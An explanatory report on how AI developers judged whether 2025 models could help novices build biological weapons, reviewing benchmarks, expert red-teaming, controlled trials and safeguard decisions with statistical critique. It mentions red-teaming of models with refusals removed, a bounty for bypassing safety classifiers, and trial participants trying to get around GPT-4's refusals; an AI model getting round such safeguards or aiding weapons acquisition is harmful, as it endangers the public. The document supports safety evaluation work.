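# How AI developers weighed conflicting biology evidence when deciding on safeguards

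## The thresholds, the safeguards and the kinds of evidence

Developers of the most capable AI language models test each new model for its ability to help people make biological weapons, and they use the results to decide how strong its safeguards should be. In 2025, two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, applied their strongest biology safeguards to new models while admitting they had not shown that the models needed them.

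In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a safeguard standard it had never activated before. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it had "not yet determined" whether the model's capabilities required that standard. In July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and runs code on a user's behalf. OpenAI wrote in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document published with the release, that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards anyway. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without them.

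Both decisions were precautionary activations. Each developer applied the stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that its model had crossed a threshold, though it had not found that the model had done so. Whether that was sensible depends a good deal on how each company worded its threshold and on what the available tests could have shown.

### Two thresholds and what they trigger

Anthropic calls its threshold CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It appears in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), or RSP, a voluntary policy that ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do. A model reaches CBRN-3 when it has the "ability to significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to "create/obtain and deploy CBRN weapons". According to an appendix, Anthropic compares what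 attackers could achieve with full access to the model with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023. In both cases, the attackers are assumed to have funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. The appendix refers to "obtaining, producing, or deploying" weapons, with "or" where the main text has "and", so by that wording help with any one of these would be enough.

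OpenAI's equivalent is the High capability threshold for biology and chemistry in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy for testing models for risks of severe harm. A model reaches the threshold if it can give novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". OpenAI measures this assistance against what novices could do with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

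Neither definition contains a number. They rely mostly on the words "significantly" and "meaningful". Anthropic admits in a footnote that it is unsure how to choose a specific threshold, and it instead keeps a confidential list of worrying capabilities. The policies use old baselines because a developer that compared each model only with the previous one could reach a dangerous model through many small steps, none of which looked alarming. Human trials cannot recreate the internet of 2021, so they use today's internet with AI tools blocked, which only approximates the baseline in either policy.

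When ASL-3 applies, classifiers (programs trained to recognise dangerous content) check prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. Anthropic also does further monitoring and pays a bug bounty to outsiders who find ways past the classifiers. It uses more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could run without any safeguards. These controls include limits on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights.

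OpenAI's High designation brings similar safeguards. The company trains the model to refuse weaponisation requests, runs a two-stage automated monitor over all of the product's traffic, bans users who try to build a biological threat, and restricts access to the model's weights. When it launched ChatGPT agent, OpenAI was also building a trusted-access programme to give vetted life-science and biodefence users fuller answers.

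These measures have drawbacks that keep developers from applying them to everything. Both companies acknowledge that the measures sometimes block legitimate questions, and OpenAI accepted more false alarms from its monitors in order to catch more dangerous content. Anthropic kept open the option of removing the ASL-3 protections if further testing showed that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold.

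### What each kind of evidence can show

Both thresholds concern uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than with a stated alternative, usually the internet alone. Published figures for uplift come in several forms that are easy to confuse. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices' accuracy on difficult biology tasks was about 5% with the internet alone and a little over 17% when they also had language models. That is a gain of 12 percentage points, or a ratio of roughly 3.4. The paper's headline figure is higher, at 4.16, because it is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of being right (right answers against wrong ones) and is always further from 1 than the plain ratio.

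Developers draw on four kinds of evidence about uplift, and only two of them measure it directly.

**Benchmarks** are fixed sets of questions with known answers. They are easy to run and repeat on every new model, so they make up most of the record. The most important one here is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), written by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Its questions are about troubleshooting virology experiments, and many combine text with images. In the hardest format, the model must select every true statement in a list, and no false ones, to get any credit. A guesser who flips a coin for each statement has a 1 in 16 chance of success with four statements and a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 gives an expert average of 22.1%. According to Zhang and colleagues, each expert had 15 to 30 minutes per question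 and could consult anything except language models and colleagues. The low average therefore reflects strict scoring and limited time as well as hard questions. Because the format affects scores, the 22.1% is not comparable with the average human baseline of 40% that OpenAI gives for its own set of 350 SecureBio virology questions.

Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight benchmarks. Over that period, the top score on the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) rose more than fourfold, and OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists.

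Benchmarks don't measure how well a person can use a model. Experts write the questions in technical language and include the relevant details. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, point out that a novice may not know what to ask, or may fail to notice that an answer is wrong. A benchmark score can therefore overstate how much a model would help a novice. Zhang and colleagues found that on most of their benchmarks, models working alone outscored novices who had the same kind of models to help them. Benchmarks can also understate the help, since a real user can go back to a model for hours and correct mistakes, while a benchmark usually allows one attempt.

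In **expert red-teaming**, specialists question a model at length, usually a version without its refusal training, and judge how useful it would be to an attacker. OpenAI had seven biosecurity experts spend three to five hours each with ChatGPT agent. Experts can ask follow-up questions and spot the specific error that would make a project fail. But their verdict is still an expert's opinion about what a novice could do, and there is no comparison group to check it against.

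**Text-based trials** supply that comparison group. Participants write plans or answers, some with a model and some without, and graders score the results. In Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Such a trial shows how much a model helps non-experts with the written task, but not whether their plan would work in a laboratory. Anthropic calls these trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real-world scenarios, in which access to materials, persistence and tacit knowledge also matter.

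Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by doing and seldom write down. Experts disagree about how much it matters. Anthropic reports that the experts it surveyed generally think it is important, but that some consider it overrated as a barrier. If the dissenters are right, someone with a good written plan is close to being able to carry it out, and text-based trials deserve far more weight than their critics give them.

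**Wet-lab trials** test the point by having participants carry out physical laboratory tasks. They are rare, and the public ones before 2026 were either pilots with ten people or fewer or covered only short tasks. In a larger trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Active Site, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt five tasks modelled on a virology workflow. But the researchers supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one project. The laboratory work had also ended in August 2025, and developers had released newer models by the time the paper appeared.

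### Why passing an easy test settles little

Anthropic divides its tests into rule-out evaluations, where a low enough score shows that a model is below a threshold, and harder rule-in evaluations, where a high enough score shows that a model has crossed it. Most of the company's tests are rule-out evaluations, because rule-in evaluations typically involve human trials and are much more difficult to run. A single test can also serve both purposes. For one set of long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling the capability out, a score above 80% as ruling it in, and anything between as a reason for more evaluation.

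An easy test measures knowledge or skill that a dangerous model would need but that is not dangerous by itself. Suppose that every dangerous model would pass a certain test, and that half of the harmless ones would too. A model that fails must then be harmless, but a pass only doubles the odds that a model is dangerous, so odds of 1 to 10 become 1 to 5. As models improve, more of the harmless ones pass, until a pass provides no information.

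By May 2025 the VCT had reached that stage. Anthropic had used the experts' average score as its bar, and even Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model released under the lower ASL-2 standard, scored above it.

A failed test is informative only if the testers got the model's best performance. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions will score badly even if it could answer them. Both companies therefore test versions with the refusals removed, and OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompting or tools may later draw out more.

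### How to read a trial that finds nothing

Chance makes trials with people difficult to interpret. A trial may find no statistically significant difference between the groups, called a null result, even if there is an effect. How strongly a null result counts against an effect depends on the trial's statistical power, the probability that it would detect an effect of a given size if the effect existed.

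In a hypothetical trial, 50 novices have the internet and another 50 also have a model, which doubles the true success rate on some task from 10% to 20%. With the usual 5% standard for significance, this trial has a power of just under 30%, so about seven in ten such trials would give a null result despite the real effect. Researchers would need about 200 people in each group to reach the conventional 80% power.

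Suppose the results come out as expected, with 5 successes in the internet group and 10 in the model group. The difference is not significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, runs from about 0.7 to 5.4. The model might slightly hinder people or make them five times as likely to succeed, so the trial does not show that it had no effect.

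Hard tasks reduce statistical power further. If the true success rate doubled from 2% to 4%, the same trial would have less than 10% power, because almost nobody in either group would succeed. In a null result, the upper end of the confidence interval therefore matters most, because the trial is reassuring only about effects larger than that.

### Who has to prove what

Under version 2.2 of the RSP, which took effect on 14 May 2025 and which Anthropic rewrote in 2026, the company can keep a new model at ASL-2 only if it shows that the model's capabilities are "sufficiently far below" the thresholds. It has to argue that it has identified the most likely and consequential routes to harm, and produce strong test evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills. It must also show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources cannot get useful help from the model, and forecast informally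 whether further training or better techniques will change the results before the next round of tests. If Anthropic cannot make this case, it commits to treating the model as though it has passed the threshold. It then applies ASL-3 safeguards and checks that the model does not need the next level up, which concerns help to state weapons programmes.

A benchmark score above the experts' average does not prove that a model is dangerous, but it removes one reason for ruling danger out. A null result from a small trial does not restore that reason, because a trial with low statistical power can miss even a large effect. Anthropic anticipated this uncertainty in a footnote to its policy, which allows for a "substantial period" in which models are not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company still cannot rule out the risk to its satisfaction.

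One objection is that the rule may require strict safeguards once easy tests can no longer rule out danger, whether or not the model is dangerous. The reply is that omitting a needed safeguard is a much worse mistake than adding a needless one. The omission could contribute to mass death, whereas a needless safeguard takes engineering effort and blocks some questions, and the company can later remove it. That seems right, but neither this argument nor the policy establishes how much margin is enough. The first version of the RSP had a sixfold safety buffer. Anthropic dropped it in October 2024 because it considered the science of evaluations too immature to fix a precise figure. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model is far enough below the threshold.

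OpenAI's framework has no such default. An internal Safety Advisory Group checks whether a model's results on automated tests have crossed preset scores. It can ask for deeper study, including wet-lab work, and it makes a recommendation by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Company leadership then decides. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal finding. But the framework does not require the company to treat an unresolved case as High, so OpenAI's precaution with ChatGPT agent was voluntary.

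## The early human trials that found little or no effect

When Anthropic and OpenAI made their 2025 decisions, most published controlled trials had found no significant uplift. The argument had started in 2023, when Emily Soice and colleagues gave chatbots to three small groups of students without scientific training and concluded that language models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, 2024). The exercise had no control group, so nobody could tell how much the students would have found with a search engine alone. The trials that followed added an internet-only group for comparison.

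### Attack plans on paper

The first trial came from RAND, an American policy research organisation. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest divided 45 researchers into 15 teams of three, each playing a malicious group planning a biological attack. Twelve of the teams made up the main comparison. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a language model. RAND tried to put someone with biology experience in each of the twelve teams, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan over seven weeks.

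Eight experts scored the plans for biological and operational feasibility on a 9-point scale. The researchers took the square root of the product of the two scores, so a plan with a 5 and a 1 scored 2.2, below a plan with two 3s. The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the teams with a model averaged 3.30. If models made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance 64% of the time. None of the plans was good enough for an attacker to carry out.

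The published team scores imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points for the effect of model access. Even a gain of 0.8 would have raised the internet-only average to about 4.3, and the satisfactory range starts at 7, so these models did not turn poor plans into workable ones for these teams. The trial could easily have missed a gain of half a point. Mouton and colleagues admitted that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk", but they also concluded, much less cautiously, that planning such an attack was beyond the models of summer 2023. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought RAND might have overstated its conclusion, because the trial tested only how well teams wrote plans.

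The trial also produced no estimate of uplift for novices, the people that both companies' thresholds are about. RAND ran two extra teams with little experience of biology or language models, but no comparable team worked with the internet alone. Both teams had a model, and their plans ranked last and third from last. The models were ordinary versions with their safeguards on, and one refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to search engines. Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. The best plan came from a team highly experienced with language models, but Mouton and colleagues credited it mostly to the team's careful reading of scientific papers.

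OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a larger trial the same month. The 100 participants worked alone. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Participants had up to five hours to write answers to five tasks, one for each stage of making and using a biological weapon. The graders did not know who had used the model.

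On a 10-point scale for accuracy, the experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 higher than those without it, and the students scored 0.25 higher. The gains in completeness were 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI had chosen a score of 8 out of 10 as a level of increased concern, and on almost every task, more people reached it with GPT-4 than without.

None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. It does this because, among many comparisons, some will look significant by chance. A footnote adds that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested nothing else. That doesn't prove the gain was real, since researchers who measure enough things can pick out a favorable result afterwards, but it does mean the null result offers little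 reassurance. OpenAI made a similar point, arguing that standard statistical methods guard against false alarms, while in this field a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm.

The experts and students also used different versions of GPT-4, so these figures don't establish that experts gain more than novices. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version and spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its refusals. The students were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had intended. OpenAI's headline finding was that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift", but the company also said that 100 people were enough to detect only very large effects. The true gain could therefore have been larger than the mild one it measured.

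Meta tested Llama 3 in a similar way and published much less about it. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), teams of two, with either no formal training or a moderate amount, had six hours to plan a fictitious biological or chemical attack. The control teams used the internet, while the rest also had Llama 3, which could search the web, draw on hundreds of scientific papers and run code. Experts scored the plans on criteria such as scientific accuracy and the chance of success. Meta found no significant uplift overall, for either of two model sizes, or for biological or chemical scenarios separately. It judged the risk from releasing the models to be low.

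Meta says that a power analysis showed its sample was large enough, but it doesn't report the number of teams or the size of any effect. Without knowing what size of effect the sample was meant to detect, readers can't tell whether Meta ruled out a small benefit or only a very large one. The separate results for each model and type of weapon don't help much, because each is based on fewer teams than the overall result.

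The RAND and OpenAI trials were also less independent of each other than they might look. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, supplied 18 of RAND's 45 participants and two of its eight judges, and it designed and graded OpenAI's tasks. Peppin and colleagues pointed out that the same contractor kept appearing, but they still read the trials as evidence that current models did not meaningfully raise the risk of an attack. The trials were too small to support that conclusion. Their better argument, which didn't depend on the trials, was that information is only an early step and an attacker still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

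### Two small laboratory trials

In 2024 Anthropic tried to find out how much of an obstacle tacit knowledge is in laboratory work. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a pilot in which eight people carried out basic biology protocols in a laboratory, some with a version of Claude and the others with only the internet. The company saw no evidence that Claude helped, but everyone in both groups did surprisingly well on all the tasks. Anthropic concluded that the pilot was not strong evidence about uplift in either direction, but that tacit knowledge might be less of a bottleneck than many people had suggested.

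Anthropic treated a trial in which its model made no difference as a reason for more concern. This follows from the dispute over tacit knowledge. If novices can do the laboratory work from written instructions, their lack of practice is much less of a barrier, and a model that writes better instructions is more dangerous.

The pilot had eight participants, which is far too few to measure a difference between two groups but enough to cast doubt on a claim that novices can't do something. If all eight had completed a task, for example, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would have been about 63%.

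The bigger problem is that the protocols were basic. People who follow a simple procedure correctly may still fail at a long and delicate one, where a small mistake on the first day ruins the result a week later. When Hong and colleagues later set 153 novices harder tasks, only about 5% of those with language models and 7% of those without completed the core sequence. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, still describes non-experts' limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill as significant barriers. Anthropic's reading is reasonable for simple laboratory work but unproven for the harder work that matters most.

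The success of the internet-only group also complicates any argument about uplift. If novices can already do a laboratory task using web pages, a model can add little there, and any danger it adds must come from help with planning, obtaining materials or more difficult procedures. The pilot gives at least as much reason to worry about biological attacks in general as about Claude.

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, had the same problem with easy tasks. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) reports that they had been studying since July 2024 how GPT-4o could help people with laboratory work. They published their results in December 2025, too late for the decisions of that May and July. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025)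 recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. Their task over three days was to insert a gene into harmless bacteria and get the bacteria to make a protein.

On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without, and laboratory analysis confirmed the protein for three and two people respectively. All of these differences favour ChatGPT, but each is weak evidence that it helped. If ChatGPT had no effect, a first-attempt gap of two people or more would still appear about half the time. With five people in each group, a standard exact test gives a significant result only if one group has at least four more successes than the other.

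The researchers also helped participants in both groups who got stuck, and a lone attacker could not count on such help. Romero-Severson and colleagues warned that the internet group's results were therefore not a true baseline. They recommended tasks that almost nobody can finish without a model, because a control group that mostly succeeds leaves no room to measure uplift. This works only if a fair number of the people with a model finish, and very few did in the 153-person trial.

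Watching people work was more informative than counting successes. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk, the model repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on machines without one. The problem seemed to go away with o1, but users complained that its answers were so long that reading them slowed the work. A benchmark of written questions would probably miss both problems.

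### Better models or a different test

In September 2025 Anthropic argued that the RAND result no longer held for newer models. In Anthropic's own trial, people with Claude Opus 4 had written much better plans for acquiring a biological weapon than people with only the internet. Anthropic described RAND's research design as similar and said that the leading models of mid-2025 were substantially better than those of late 2023. Mouton and colleagues had written that it was an open question how long their finding would last.

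The two trials had quite different designs. RAND's main teams mostly included someone with biology experience, had seven weeks, and used models that often refused to help. Anthropic allowed up to two days and removed Claude's safeguards. Either change could have widened the gap by itself, because people with less time are less likely to find the same material through a search engine, and a model that answers is more useful than one that refuses. Anthropic's groups were also small. Comparing the two trials therefore can't show how much of the difference came from better models.

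Anthropic's earlier trials are a better guide because the same company set broadly similar tasks. In 2024 it reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3, though Peppin and colleagues note that it did not specify the sample size or fully report the statistics. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (March 2025) describes small experiments in which groups with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet seemed to outperform groups with only the internet. Even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice, and Anthropic judged that its models could not reliably guide a novice through the key practical steps. Anthropic reported the larger gains with Claude Opus 4 two months later.

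These trials were all small, and the company ran them on its own products, but their results are consistent with benchmark scores. Within about a year, Claude went from scoring below expert virologists on the VCT to scoring comfortably above them. Zhang and colleagues later found large gains on written biology tasks using models from 2025, which also suggests that the early null results had gone out of date.

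To stay at ASL-2 in May 2025, Anthropic had to show that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold. The early null results gave almost no support for that claim, whether better models or a different test explained the change. RAND had tested older models that refused, mostly with experienced teams. OpenAI had removed the refusals only for experts, and Meta had published too little for anyone to judge what its trial could have detected.

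The early human trials didn't settle whether the threshold had been crossed, and Anthropic's newer planning trial didn't show that it had been. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* argues that existing tests miss the physical bottlenecks behind much of the scepticism, and that answering the sceptics will probably require trials in which people do the laboratory work.

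## Claude Opus 4, May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards, while Claude Sonnet 4, the less capable model, stayed at ASL-2. Anthropic was confident that neither model needed ASL-4, the level above ASL-3, and that Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3. It was not confident that Opus 4 could do without ASL-3, so it activated those safeguards as a "precautionary, provisional action".

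Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous capabilities, tested several versions of each model from different stages of training, including some without safety training. Its report gave the highest score that any version had reached. A second internal team criticised the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then made the decision. They may have seen more worrying figures than the public has, because the system card mostly gives the scores of the final models and Anthropic keeps some results and thresholds secret.

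In practice, the decision on safeguards was about biology, although the CBRN-3 threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic ran only biology tests itself and relied on government partners for the rest. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the new classifiers covered only biological weapons at first.

### The results against Anthropic's own thresholds

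Anthropic published a threshold for most of its biology tests. The table compares Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released under ASL-2 in February 2025. Some of the Sonnet 3.7 results come from the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*.

| Test | Threshold | Claude Sonnet 3.7 (ASL-2) | Claude Sonnet 4 (ASL-2) | Claude Opus 4 (ASL-3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition-planning trial | Uplift of 2.8 times or less is acceptable; 5 times or more, or "raw uplift" of 0.8, is a significant added risk | 2.1 times, later regraded as 1.53 | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |
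| Long-form virology, task 1 | Below 0.5 rules ASL-3 out; above 0.8 rules it in | Lower than Sonnet 4 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | Same as task 1 | Lower than Sonnet 4 | 0.635 | 0.720 |
| VCT | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above, but lower than Sonnet 3.7 | Above, and slightly higher than Sonnet 3.7 |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Expert level on 27 of 33 | 18 | 17 | 17 |
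| LAB-Bench, four tasks | Human level on all four | Lower than Sonnet 4 on three | Near human level on three | Human level or better on three |
| DNA-order screening | Full task, for at least one pathogen | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| Deloitte's red-teaming | No number; would release without ASL-3 safeguards meaningfully raise the risk? | No | Some improvement, not enough to matter | Substantially more risk in some areas; critical errors remained |

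LAB-Bench is a multiple-choice test of laboratory-related skills. The DNA test checks whether a model can design an order that a gene-synthesis company's safety screening would miss and that would still work in a laboratory. No model designed an order that met both conditions.

Opus 4 fell short on several of these tests. It did not match the experts on enough of the weapons questions, and it scored substantially below the human baseline at reading scientific figures, one of the LAB-Bench tasks. Strictly, failing a single rule-out evaluation should be enough to clear a model. Anthropic instead weighed the results together and did not treat the failures as offsetting the high scores.

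Anthropic had a fairly good reason to discount the result on the weapons questions. Graders marked the answers by hand against answers from people with relevant doctorates, and Anthropic considered the marking unreliable. The May system card gives Sonnet 3.7 a score of 18, but the February card gave the same model 17. Such noise could explain a difference of one or two questions, but hardly the ten that separated Opus 4 from the threshold. A better explanation is that the threshold may be too high, since a novice might get a lot of help from a model that beats specialists on half the questions.

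Anthropic also tested Opus 4 on long-form virology tasks, in which a model uses software tools to work through many steps of acquiring a pathogen. SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, a scientific consultancy, helped Anthropic build the tasks. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on the first task, above Anthropic's published threshold for ruling ASL-3 in. It scored 0.720 on the second, in the middle zone where Anthropic's rule calls for more evaluation. Anthropic wrote only that the two scores increased its level of concern.

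The 0.83 is the best result from five attempts, which makes it less decisive. A novice who ran the model five times might not know which answer to trust. Anthropic made this point about another test, a set of questions on engineering harmless organisms. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on that test but reached 0.81 when Anthropic counted only the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic thought the average was the fairer measure because an attacker couldn't check which answers were right. It did not apply the same caution to the virology scores. Most of the improvement on the virology tasks also came from designing molecular sequences on a computer, while the models improved less at writing laboratory protocols.

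Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience questioned the models over three days and judged whether releasing them without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk of harm. This red-teaming had no numerical threshold. The staff noted substantially increased risk with Opus 4 in certain parts of the process of acquiring a weapon, but they also found critical errors in both new models' answers. In February, Anthropic had reported that Sonnet 3.7's errors would have prevented success in the real world. In May, it made the weaker claim that the new models' errors would have prevented success "for many actors".

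Deloitte staff wrote the weapons questions, helped build the virology tasks, questioned the models and graded the planning trial. If Deloitte misjudged which steps are hardest for an attacker, that mistake would affect half of the table.

### The acquisition-planning trial

Only one test in the table compared people with a model to people without one. Anthropic hired participants through SepalAI and Mercor, two companies that supply workers to AI developers. In groups of 8 to 10, they had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed, along with research tools and a mode in which Claude reasons at length before answering. Participants could use any software, but Anthropic gave them no hints on how to use it. Deloitte then graded the plans with a detailed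 rubric covering the key steps.

The control group averaged 25%, the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Dividing by the control group's score gives Anthropic's uplift figures of 1.70 and 2.53 (the printed averages give slightly lower ratios because of rounding). Every participant also had critical failures. In a later account of the trial, Anthropic said that participants with the Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, had substantially fewer of them than the control group.

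Anthropic based its thresholds on an analysis of how much risk different levels of uplift would add. Under that analysis, the risk would remain acceptable with uplift of up to 2.8 times. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53 times, which is below that limit, but Anthropic judged the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

That was the right decision, because the trial was far too small to distinguish an uplift of 2.53 from one of 2.8. Opus 4's uplift would have been 2.8 if the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%. In a group of 8 to 10 people, a single plan scoring 20 to 25 points lower would have reduced the average by that much.

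Anthropic reported the two averages as 25% ± 13% and 63% ± 13%, without explaining the "±" or giving a range for the uplift, the ratio between them. The ranges that follow are this report's own calculations. If 13 is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average, then with eight people in each group the 95% confidence interval for the uplift would be about 1.7 to 3.7. If 13 is instead the 95% margin of error for each average, the interval would be about 1.4 to 4.4, and some standard methods put its upper end slightly above 5.

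Both intervals include 2.8. Someone with no prior view about the size of the uplift would put the chance that it is above 2.8 at about 30% on the first reading and 36% on the second. A developer that has to show a model is safely below a threshold can't do so when there is about a one-in-three chance that the model is above it.

Both intervals are also entirely above 1, so there is little doubt that Opus 4 helped these participants score higher, though how much it helped is uncertain. The early human trials had left open whether models helped at all with written attack plans.

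For Sonnet 4, the same calculation gives an interval of about 1.1 to 2.5 if the "±" is a standard deviation, and about 0.9 to 3.0 if it is a margin of error. The trial therefore clears Sonnet 4 on one reading but narrowly fails to on the other.

The choice of rubric may matter more than chance. In February Anthropic reported an uplift of about 2.1 for Sonnet 3.7, and Deloitte's updated rubric later put it at 1.53. That change is much larger than the gap between Opus 4's 2.53 and the 2.8 threshold, but Anthropic kept the same thresholds. If the old rubric had raised Opus 4's result in the same proportion, the uplift would have been about 3.5, well above the acceptable level. Nobody has published such a regrading, and the proportion might not hold. Still, the test was less precise than a threshold of 2.8 implies.

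### Why the trial could not have shown that the threshold was crossed

The upper threshold was five times the control group's score of 25%, or 125%, as Epoch AI pointed out in its review. If scores stop at 100%, the uplift would have been only fourfold even if everyone in the Opus 4 group had written a perfect plan.

Anthropic's alternative mark, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, doesn't help much. Anthropic did not define the term. If it means the difference between the two average scores, participants with Claude would have had to score 80 percentage points above the control group, for an average of 105%. Epoch AI suggested dividing that difference by the average score of the group with the model. By that formula, a raw uplift of 0.8 equals an uplift of 5, because the control group's average would be one fifth of the other group's. Under either definition, a trial can reach the mark only if the control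 group averages 20% or less.

With a control group at 25%, this trial could have helped rule out ASL-3 or left the question open, but it could not have ruled ASL-3 in. Anthropic could have predicted this from its trials of Sonnet 3.7, in which the control groups averaged 24% and 27%.

The February system card does include a score that participants could have reached. Before those trials, Anthropic had registered an average score of 80% in the group with the model as a sign of ASL-3 capability, and it took a score below 50% to mean that several key steps were wrong. If "raw uplift" of 0.8 was a careless description of that 80%, the trial could have ruled ASL-3 in after all, and Opus 4's 63% fell between the two scores. That reading would fit Anthropic's conclusion better than the published thresholds do, but it isn't what the May system card says.

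Even with a reachable threshold, the ratio would be hard to interpret because it compares marks on a rubric, not chances of success. Suppose an attacker had to get five separate steps right, and each group's average mark were its chance of getting any one step right. The chance of getting all five right would be about 0.1% for the control group and about 10% for the group with Opus 4, a hundredfold difference from marks that differ by a factor of 2.5. But if everyone made the same fatal mistake, both groups would fail every time, and the model would not have increased the chance of success.

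Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know how uplift on a test translates into real-world uplift, and said that its best estimates came from a probabilistic model. It took the limits of 2.8 and 5, originally meant for a real-world trial, and applied them to a written one "to be conservative". This is conservative if a model helps people more on paper than in practice, but the five-step example shows how that assumption could be wrong.

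### Which evidence carried the decision

Anthropic kept Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 at ASL-2, so a result that all three models shared can't explain why only Opus 4 got stricter safeguards. This rules out the VCT, the weapons questions and the DNA test as explanations. Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the expert average on the VCT, and Opus 4 did no better than Sonnet 4 on the weapons questions.

The remaining evidence is mainly the planning trial, the virology tasks and the red-teaming. Anthropic named virus acquisition tasks, red-teaming and software tool use as areas where Opus 4 was substantially stronger. Several outside red-teamers told the company that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested. The planning trial probably counted most, because it was the closest of these tests to the threshold's wording about helping people with basic technical backgrounds,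 and its result was the only one that Anthropic directly described as too close to rule ASL-3 out.

Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, gave TIME much the same account. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo reported Kaplan's view that people in the trials had performed significantly better with Opus 4 than with Google search or earlier models. Kaplan said Anthropic wanted to "bias towards caution" if it was unsure whether it could rule out the model giving substantial help to a novice terrorist. He added, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky".

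Kaplan also told TIME that Anthropic's modelling suggested a person might be able to make a pandemic virus with Opus 4's help. This claim goes further than the published results, in which every plan had critical failures and Opus 4 still performed poorly in key parts of the process. The modelling may justify the claim, but outsiders can't check, because the system card only mentions that a probabilistic model exists.

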